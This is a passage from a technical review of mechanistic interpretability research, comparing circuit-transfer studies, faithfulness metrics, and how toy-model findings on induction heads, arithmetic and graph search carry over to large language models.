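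A control experiment showed that the method can detect a real difference. The researchers trained small transformers on prompts that start with a cue, which determines whether the model must copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. They used six models in which disabling attention heads damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and disabling MLPs did the reverse. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by only 0.211, and connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

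The evidence for a single mechanism has gaps. In every model, the extra connections had a small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points on their own condition. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the way they disabled the other connections, because the advantage vanished when they set those connections to zero instead. But zeroing also reduced accuracy in the three largest models to near chance, which would hide any advantage. When they replaced the connections with average values, the advantage wasn't statistically significant, but in the largest model the gain was 14.1 points on the extra connections' own condition and 9.3 on the others.

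The researchers also copied activations at the final position from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output nearly always followed the copied activations. But they made this swap late in the network, at or next to the last layer in three of the five models, by which point the model has probably already found the word to copy. The test shows that the model represents the answer the same way for rare and common words, but not that it finds the answer the same way.

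The extraction method also either keeps a connection at every token position or drops it at every position, so the study can't rule out that the model uses the same connection at different positions for different bands.

### Pairs that fail in both directions

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) made larger changes to the prompts. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks and tested GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In one task, the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In another, it receives a list of objects in labelled boxes and has to name the object in one of the boxes.

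For each variant, the researchers ranked the connections by their estimated effect on the answer and kept the top 5% as the circuit. A circuit scores 100 if it matches the full model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one, and 0 if it does no better than a model with the whole circuit disabled. They then ran each circuit on the other variant in the pair. A transfer fails if the transferred circuit scores lower than the variant's own circuit by more than a noise floor, which is typically about six points.

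Number of pairs, by the directions in which circuits transferred:

| Task | Both | One | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Copying a sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Rai and colleagues regard the seven pairs in the last column as their strongest evidence that one task can involve different mechanisms. In each of the three models, one of these pairs compares ordinary names with labels such as "Person X". The three box pairs compare a question about the last of eight boxes with a question about an earlier box.

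These seven cases are weaker evidence than they seem, because the noise floor doesn't include variation from extracting the circuits. Rai and colleagues estimated it by resampling the 200 test prompts while keeping the circuit fixed, but circuits extracted from separate halves of the same variant had an overlap of only 0.58. In three of the seven pairs, one of the two failures exceeded the noise floor by at most two points.

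Their full results also show how much a circuit's score can depend on the prompts used to extract it. In GPT-2, the letter circuit scored 83 on the letter labels. A circuit extracted from ordinary names in both orders scored 56 on them, but one extracted only from sentences that mention the giver first scored 77. On passive sentences, this giver-first circuit scored 85, while the circuit extracted from passive sentences scored 52. Extraction can evidently miss useful connections even for the variant it is run on, so a low score after transfer may reflect a poor circuit rather than a different mechanism.

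Extraction can also merge two mechanisms into one circuit. In Llama, the circuit for addition scored 92 on addition and −17 on the box task, while the circuit for the box task scored 60 on the box task and 12 on addition. A circuit extracted from an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 92 on addition and 70 on the box task. Finding a circuit that works on pooled problems from two generators therefore does not show that the model uses one mechanism for both. Extracting a separate circuit from each generator's problems would be more informative.

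### Do the two studies conflict?

The experiments are compatible, despite their different conclusions. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed only which words filled a fixed pattern, while Rai and colleagues also changed the wording, the number of items and the position of the answer. Both studies include copying, and their results for it agree. All nine of Rai and colleagues' copying pairs transferred in both directions.

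Both sets of results also show that overlap is a poor measure of whether two circuits are the same mechanism. In Rai and colleagues' experiments, the median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions and 0.55 for those that transferred in only one. Pairs that failed in both directions had a median overlap of 0.45, which is higher than the 0.385 overlap between repeated extractions from a single band in the largest Pythia model.

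The studies differ in how they interpret one-way transfer. In the largest Pythia model, circuits from the two rarer bands got 92.1% of prompts right in the two more common bands, but circuits from the more common bands got only 71.7% right in the rarer ones. Rai and colleagues would probably count this as one-way transfer, which they take as a sign that one mechanism includes the other or that the two partly overlap. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the gap to circuit size, since circuits for rarer words kept more connections.

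Rai and colleagues' circuits all keep the same share of a model's connections, so differences in size can't explain why some transfer in only one direction. But a fixed size could cause a similar problem if one variant needs more connections than the limit allows. One-way transfer is therefore weak evidence for a second mechanism.

### What a circuit's score depends on

Transfer tests compare scores, and a circuit's score depends on how researchers disable the rest of the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) re-examined a well-known GPT-2 circuit for the task with Mary and John. Its discoverers had reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name. Miller and colleagues varied whether they disabled whole components or single connections, which replacement values they used, and whether they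 made the replacement at every token. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. Scores also varied widely between prompts under the same method.

Bayat Makou and colleagues found a similarly large effect. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, including those the extraction method did not select. Testing the common core this way raised its accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest.

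Which connections belong in the circuit can depend on the method used to test them. Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny transformer whose weights came from a known program instead of training. At each position, the program computes what share of the characters so far are x's. It uses one of the connections only to get the position of each character. Setting this connection to zero destroys that information, so by this test the connection belongs in the circuit. Positions are the same in every input, so replacing the connection's value with one from another input preserves the information, and this test leaves the connection out.

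The replacement values often come from the same generator as the test problems, which can hide artifacts. Anything constant across the generator's output survives the replacement. For example, a model might find the target of a full 5×5 maze by the target's fixed position in the prompt. Patching in activations from another such maze will leave this shortcut working, so the researcher may not notice that the circuit depends on it.

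### What to report when comparing generators

Researchers who claim that a new generator produced a different mechanism should report transfer in both directions. They can't simply move a circuit from one trained network to another, so the test has two parts. Within each network, they can extract a circuit using each generator's problems and run it on the other's. Between networks, they have to transfer the explanation, using the algorithm they found in the network trained on generator A to predict the effects of interventions in the network trained on generator B, and vice versa. They can then check those predictions. The probe transfer in *MetaOthello* covers only the first part, because it took place inside single models trained on two games.

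Comparing circuits also requires repeating the extraction to measure how much scores vary by chance. Suppose a circuit extracted from generator A's problems scores 80 on generator B's problems, and a circuit extracted from B's own problems scores 88. If further extractions from B's problems score from 79 to 91, the eight-point gap is no evidence of a different mechanism. If they all score between 87 and 89, something other than extraction noise probably explains the gap.

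Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three extractions per condition, and five for models with a billion parameters or more. Extracting their 75 circuits took about 736 GPU-hours, or about ten per circuit. Small synthetic-task models should need far less. Repeated extraction measures only the noise in finding the circuit, so researchers still need several training seeds for each generator.

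The comparison should include inputs on which the candidate algorithms disagree, such as the string `)()()(` for bracket counting and nesting. Some pairs of algorithms, like those in the lookup and cancelling models, agree on every problem. Researchers then need an intervention that should affect them differently, such as forcing the head to attend equally. If no input or intervention separates the candidates, the study can't show that the two generators produced different algorithms.

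## From synthetic tasks to frontier models

Researchers who reverse-engineer small transformers usually hope to learn something about frontier models, the most capable models of their time. To infer that a frontier model uses a mechanism found in a small one, they need four premises:

1. The mechanism is a general solution to the synthetic task.
2. The feature of the synthetic data that produced the mechanism also occurs in the large model's training data.
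3. A larger model that has many other tasks to learn adopts the same mechanism.
4. The available tools would detect the mechanism in the large model, and would not report it if it were absent.

If each premise has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 41%.

We can conclude that a large model has the mechanism without the first premise, because a shortcut can carry over too. In SimpleLogic, for example, the link between the number of rules and the answer comes from the logic itself, so a large model could learn it from quite different data. The first premise matters for the further conclusion that the large model will be right on untested problems.

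Researchers can also look for the mechanism directly in the large model. If they find it there, they no longer need the second and third premises, but their argument then depends entirely on the fourth.

### Induction heads

An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. If token B followed token A earlier in a text and A comes up again, the head raises the score of B. For instance, after one mention of "Ada Quill", it makes "Quill" more likely after the next "Ada".

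The circuit needs two layers. In the first, a head at each position attends to the previous token and copies its identity, so the position of B records that A preceded it. In a later layer, the induction head at the second A attends to the position with that record and copies B.

The procedure doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, so researchers can test for it with random tokens. They place the same token twice in a random sequence and measure how strongly a head at the second occurrence attends to the token that followed the first. The first premise therefore holds well for continuing an exact repetition. In ordinary text, where the second "Ada" may refer to someone else, the procedure only gives a good guess.

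*Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* says that researchers have found induction heads in both toy models and large language models, and calls them universal in models trained on large amounts of text. The paper examines which feature of the data produces induction heads and two other phenomena, function vectors and the Hydra effect. A function vector is a set of activations that summarises the task shown by examples in the prompt, and adding it to a run without the examples helps the model do the task. The Hydra effect occurs when researchers disable one component and later components compensate for the loss.

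The first experiment compares two generators. In the hierarchical one, each sequence has a hidden variable, like the topic of a document, and each segment has its own, like the topic of a paragraph. The sequence's variable influences the segments' variables. Most tokens in a segment reflect only the segment's variable, but the last token depends on both, so a model predicts it best by also using earlier segments. The flat generator has the same segments and similar surface statistics but no sequence-wide variable, so earlier segments don't help with prediction.

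Small transformers trained on the hierarchical data developed all three phenomena, while those trained on flat data scored near zero on each. The gaps ranged from 1.8 to 4.5 standard deviations and were consistent across seeds. The exception was a cruder test of the Hydra effect that disabled whole layers instead of single heads, whose result was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests.

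The second experiment used larger models, including one trained on real text, OLMo-1B. One synthetic generator chose each token using only a fixed number of preceding tokens. The other was a grammar that built documents out of sections, sentences, subjects, verbs and objects, and varied which words were common in each document. The model trained on the first generator developed no induction heads, function vectors or Hydra effect. In the grammar-trained model, induction heads appeared suddenly after about 6,000 training steps, on a trajectory similar to OLMo-1B's, and the Hydra effect was stronger than in OLMo-1B. The researchers did not measure function vectors in OLMo-1B, to save computation, so the comparison with real text covers only induction heads and the Hydra effect.

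They conclude that hierarchy is necessary for all three phenomena. For induction heads, this goes further than the evidence, because both flat generators also removed any benefit from looking far back. A better control would be a generator that repeats random passages, which would reward looking back without having any hierarchy. The trigger-copying task in *From Shortcut to Induction Head* is already close to this. Hierarchy may be one of several ways to make earlier context useful. Since real text has both hierarchy and repeated names and phrases, the second premise holds for induction heads whichever feature matters.

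The Hydra effect is a problem for the fourth premise. If other components compensate when a researcher disables a head, the test will understate what the head normally does. The attention score can overstate a head's role, because a head can attend to the right token without contributing much to the prediction.

### Addition as trigonometry

The circuits for modular addition are general solutions over their small tables, so for addition the other three premises are the doubtful ones. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for similar circuits in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have six to eight billion parameters. On the 10,000 problems that add two numbers from 0 to 99, the models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right, respectively.

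As in the small models, the activations for a number contained points on circles, but these circles had periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, which suit decimal notation. The numbers also increased along a straight line. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the combination of line and circles a generalised helix. To add 47 and 38, a model could use the circle of period 10 to get the last digit, 5, and the line and the circle of period 100 to place the answer in the eighties.

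To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers gave it a problem with the wrong first number and then patched in activations for the right one. Patching in the full activations raised the right answer's score by 8.3 on average at the best layer. A nine-number description based on the helix raised it by 7.2, compared with 6.1 for the nine directions in which the activations vary most. The helix did worse than those directions on three other tasks, including integer division by 5 and multiplication by 1.5, so it is probably not the models' only representation of numbers.

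Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models combine the two numbers' helices with the Clock algorithm. In GPT-J, a few attention heads move both helices to the last token, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 construct the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. The main evidence for the claim that all three models use the Clock is that a helix for a+b describes the activations at the last token well. This doesn't distinguish the Clock from other methods, since the Pizza also starts from circles and ends with scores that depend on a+b.

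### Addition as a bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied some of the same models in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* and reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They used pretrained models without further training on arithmetic, and found a circuit in Llama3-8B that accounted for 96% of performance on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough for each operation.

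Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active for subtraction problems whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. In 226 − 68, it adds a little to the score of 158, as do other neurons whose patterns fit the problem. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and contrast it with a robust algorithm and with memorisation. They matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one kind of pattern, but a match required only a 60% overlap between the problems that activated the neuron most and those the pattern predicted.

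The algorithmic and heuristic accounts, which *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) presents as two camps, can both describe the same neurons. A neuron that is active whenever a sum ends in 5 is a heuristic in one account and part of the circle of period 10 in the other. As with Othello's local rules, the important question is whether the neurons together give the right answer on every problem. GPT-J's neurons don't, since the model gets about a fifth of two-number sums below 100 wrong.

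Longer sums involve steps that a modular addition table doesn't have. In a review of earlier work, *Close enough?* (2026) describes language models with separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds. It also gives one explanation for why errors in ten-digit sums tend to be off by one: noise pushes the model's internal signal for a carry across a digit boundary.

### Six months after August

Questions about months test the third premise more directly, because answering them is modular addition. Language models represent months on a circle, so a researcher who knew the toy circuits would expect a model to find the month six months after August by moving halfway around it.

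*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that when Llama-3.1-8B works out which month is six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same mechanism it uses for ordinary sums, and then converts 14 to February. It does the same for weekdays and hours. When the number of steps was at most one full cycle, the model answered 82% of the month questions, 92% of the weekday questions and 97% of the hour questions correctly.

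Interventions in layer 18 support this account. When Feucht and colleagues patched the model's representation of the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". The month answers matched the prediction about as often as the model normally answers correctly. When they patched activations from the August question into an unrelated sum, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114, but never a month. A model working only with positions on a twelve-month circle could not have distinguished 2 from 14. Among month questions that the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, patching recovered the correct sum 63% of the time. In those cases, the model went wrong in converting the sum to a month.

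About 0.2% of the MLP neurons in that layer, 28 in all, do much of the adding for all the tasks. Disabling them reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while disabling all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86%. The neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group's combined output gives the sum's position on the circle with that period. One would expect this if the helix and the bag of heuristics described the same mechanism.

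Llama's method therefore shares the main components of the toy circuits (circles, several periods, neurons tuned to them) but not their algorithm. Llama can reuse ordinary addition, which a small model trained only on months would not have, and it is poor at explicit arithmetic modulo 7, 12 and 24. This suggests that its training did little to favour a separate modular method. The result comes from one model and from questions that count forwards, and Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the model converts 14 to February.

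### Which data produce the circles

Researchers can find out which feature of the data produced a representation by retraining a model on altered data, but not by studying a pretrained model alone. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained 300-million-parameter transformers on ten billion tokens of educational web text, changing one property of the text at a time. They used a linear probe to read a number's last digit from the vector the model had learned for that number.

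Probe score for the last digit (0 is guessing, 100 is perfect):

| Change to the training text | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers per sequence | 77.2 |
| Text cut into pieces of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most one number per sequence | 45.0 |
| Text cut into pieces of two tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers exchanged with those of another sequence | 28.8 |
| Every number redrawn at random by frequency | About 0 |

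The model learns last digits from several sources, including nearby words and other numbers. Real text contains all of these, so the second premise holds for this feature, although the original modular addition models learned their circles from a different source.

A frequency analysis of the number vectors showed peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every version, even the last. Fu and colleagues found the same peaks in counts of how often each number occurs in the text. They proved that a peak is necessary but not sufficient for a linear probe to succeed. A peak means that the average vectors for different last digits differ, but the individual vectors can be so scattered around those averages that the groups still overlap. A researcher who had seen the toy circuits and then found these peaks in a language model could easily mistake a property of the text for a mechanism.

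Fu and colleagues also trained models from scratch on addition. With numbers of up to nine digits, both training methods gave the same periods and nearly perfect probes. With numbers below 1,000, the results varied with the method and the seed, and under one method the model generalised with one seed but not the other. The difference comes from the tokenizer, which makes one token out of every three digits. In 123,456 + 700,800, the last token of the answer is 256, which is 456 + 800 modulo 1,000. Longer sums therefore contain modular addition as a subproblem, whereas a sum that fits in one token doesn't.

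Changing the notation also changed the periods. Probes for periods 2, 5 and 10 were perfect on models trained on sums in base 10, and probes for periods 3, 5 and 15 were perfect on models trained in base 15. In base 16, the probes performed at chance. The circles in a language model therefore depend on decimal notation and the tokenizer as well as on the rules of arithmetic.

### A prediction about search

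The argument about search instead went from a failure in small models to a failure in large ones. After finding path merging in models trained on suitable graphs, *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* found that larger models did not learn the task more easily on graphs with up to 31 vertices. They reached an early plateau sooner, but size had no clear effect on how much training they needed to get past it.

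Letting the models write out their search steps did not solve the problem either. In one version, the model extended the record of a depth-first search one vertex at a time. In another, it repeatedly chose a visited vertex and then one of its unvisited neighbours. A few layers were enough for these tasks, but the models still struggled on larger graphs. In the first version, larger models needed fewer examples but more computation per example, so they needed no less computation overall. The researchers concluded that future transformers would not solve the search task "with standard training", though they allowed that much larger models or other training methods might.

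By spring 2026, frontier models could solve many mazes if they had room to reason in writing. *From Pixels to BFS* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) gave models images of 100 mazes on grids of up to 13×13 and asked for the shortest path or a statement that none existed.

Mazes solved out of 100, by amount of written reasoning:

| Model | None | Low | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 92 | 96 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 85 | 91 |
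| GPT-5.4-mini | 8 | 49 | 51 |

Difficulty reading the images doesn't explain the results in the first column. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 solved all eight mazes that were empty or nearly empty, but only two of the 15 in a group where walls filled a quarter of the space. Vision was the main obstacle for some other models. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, solved 31 mazes from images and 90 when given the same mazes as text.

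The broad version of the 2024 prediction was that transformers would not learn to search well even in writing. That looks wrong for mazes of this size. The narrower version is harder to judge because these models had more than standard next-token training. Grid mazes are also easier than arbitrary graphs in one respect, since the coordinates show the direction of the goal.

The results without reasoning fit the idea that models can search only a short distance in a single pass, but they don't measure that distance cleanly. The model writes its path one move at a time, which takes many passes, and the answer format lists the path's length before the path, so the model may have to state the length before it writes any moves. By contrast, the small graph models only had to choose the next vertex.

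GPT-5.5 at medium effort solved only four of ten harder mazes on 20×20 grids, and three of those four had no route to the goal. Rodríguez Salgado attributes the failures to step-by-step search that outgrows the available tokens, and two answers did hit the limit of 8,192. But in three other failures, the model gave the right path length and the scorer rejected its path. The scorer stored at most 50 shortest paths for each maze, so it may have rejected some correct answers.

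Rodríguez Salgado also argues that all the models copy the maze into a text grid and then try out routes. The readable examples come mainly from Claude models, and the evidence for GPT-5.5 is indirect. Valmeekam and colleagues' experiment with swapped traces showed that a written search needn't be how the model finds its path.

Written reasoning makes a similar difference on mazes from the generators used to train small transformers. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* used mazes generated by depth-first search with extra connections. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed on almost all the 5×5 mazes when it had to answer directly but solved 78% when told to reason first. Gemini 2.5 Flash, also told to reason first, solved 86% of them when the input listed the connections but 34% when it showed the maze as a grid of characters. A solver whose representation of the maze did not depend on the input format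 would do equally well on both. *MMGR* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) used mazes generated by depth-first search and Wilson's algorithm. Gemini 3 Pro solved 59% of them in text, while no image or video generator drew a correct solution more than 10% of the time.

These evaluations measure only the models' outputs, so they can't show whether path merging occurs inside them. The second premise is doubtful here, because small models learned to search best from graphs designed to require long lookaheads, and nobody designs ordinary text that way. The fourth is also doubtful, because the number of runs needed for the method that revealed path merging grows with the number of layers and the square of the input length. A model with 80 layers and a 10,000-token input would need about 80,000 times as many runs per example as the six-layer model with its 128-token input, before counting the additional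 features to test.

### Between toy tasks and real text

Some researchers try to narrow the gap between synthetic tasks and frontier models by training pretrained language models on a synthetic task. In *TinySQL*, Quirke, Neo and colleagues (2025) trained three models, with 33 million, 500 million and one billion parameters, to turn requests into SQL, a language for querying databases. For example, the model receives "Show me the salary from employees" with a description of the table, and has to write `SELECT salary FROM employees`. The generator controls the difficulty of the query and the wording of the request separately.

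This design exposed two shortcuts. In the first version of the data, line breaks made the queries easier to read, and the models came to rely on them to find column names. After removing the line breaks, Quirke and colleagues gave the smallest model prompts in which the request and the table description used different names. The model took the table name from the description but the column name from the request, whether or not the table had such a column. That worked in training because the generator always used the same name in both places. The researchers then added versions of the data with synonyms, so that a model asked for "earnings" has to find the column called "salary".

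The project also shows how quickly the fourth premise can weaken as models grow. Quirke and colleagues used an automatic method to find the most important connections, then disabled every attention head not attached to one. The smallest model, which has two layers, still answered 85% of the simplest queries correctly. In the two larger models, accuracy fell to between 5% and 10%. It recovered to 72% and 82% when they kept all the heads in any layer that contained an important one, but for the largest model this meant keeping all the heads in 14 of its 16 layers.

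Similar heads mattered in versions of the smallest model trained on easier and harder queries. Quirke and colleagues take this as a sign that training converges on the same mechanism. But the versions all started from the same pretrained weights, so they may simply have kept heads they already had.

### Small models or large ones first?

Researchers disagree about how much of this work should start with toy models. Quirke and colleagues argue that relying on toy tasks makes interpretability methods hard to validate and compare. Nikankin and colleagues chose models without extra arithmetic training because they wanted to study the mechanisms that ordinary language training produces. They argue that earlier work, which found circular number features in models with such extra training, described only part of a more complex mechanism.

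The question about August is the best evidence for going straight to large models. The prediction from toy circuits was reasonable and specific but wrong about the algorithm. Further study of modular addition in small transformers could not have revealed this, because Llama's algorithm depended on what else it had learned. Expectations from toy models can also mislead, as the peaks in plain counts of numbers show.

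Feucht and colleagues knew what to test partly because of the toy models. They took from the small circuits both the hypothesis they rejected and the idea of looking for several periods, which turned out to be right. Small models also allow experiments that would be too expensive with frontier models. Fu and colleagues, for example, trained a separate model for each change to the text and for each number base. Researchers who establish that a finished model adds in base 10 still can't tell from studying it what it would have learned from text written in base 15.

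The two approaches also need different evidence. If a toy result is only a hypothesis to test in the large model, it doesn't matter much whether the toy circuit was an artifact of its data generator. If the toy result has to support a conclusion without that test, as in the prediction about search, every premise has to hold.

Path merging could be such a hypothesis. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* suggests that a language model might use a form of path merging in reasoning, where the representation of each fact also stores the facts that follow from it. In a model with public weights, researchers could train probes to read those stored facts, intervene to remove one, and check whether the model stops drawing the conclusions that depend on it.
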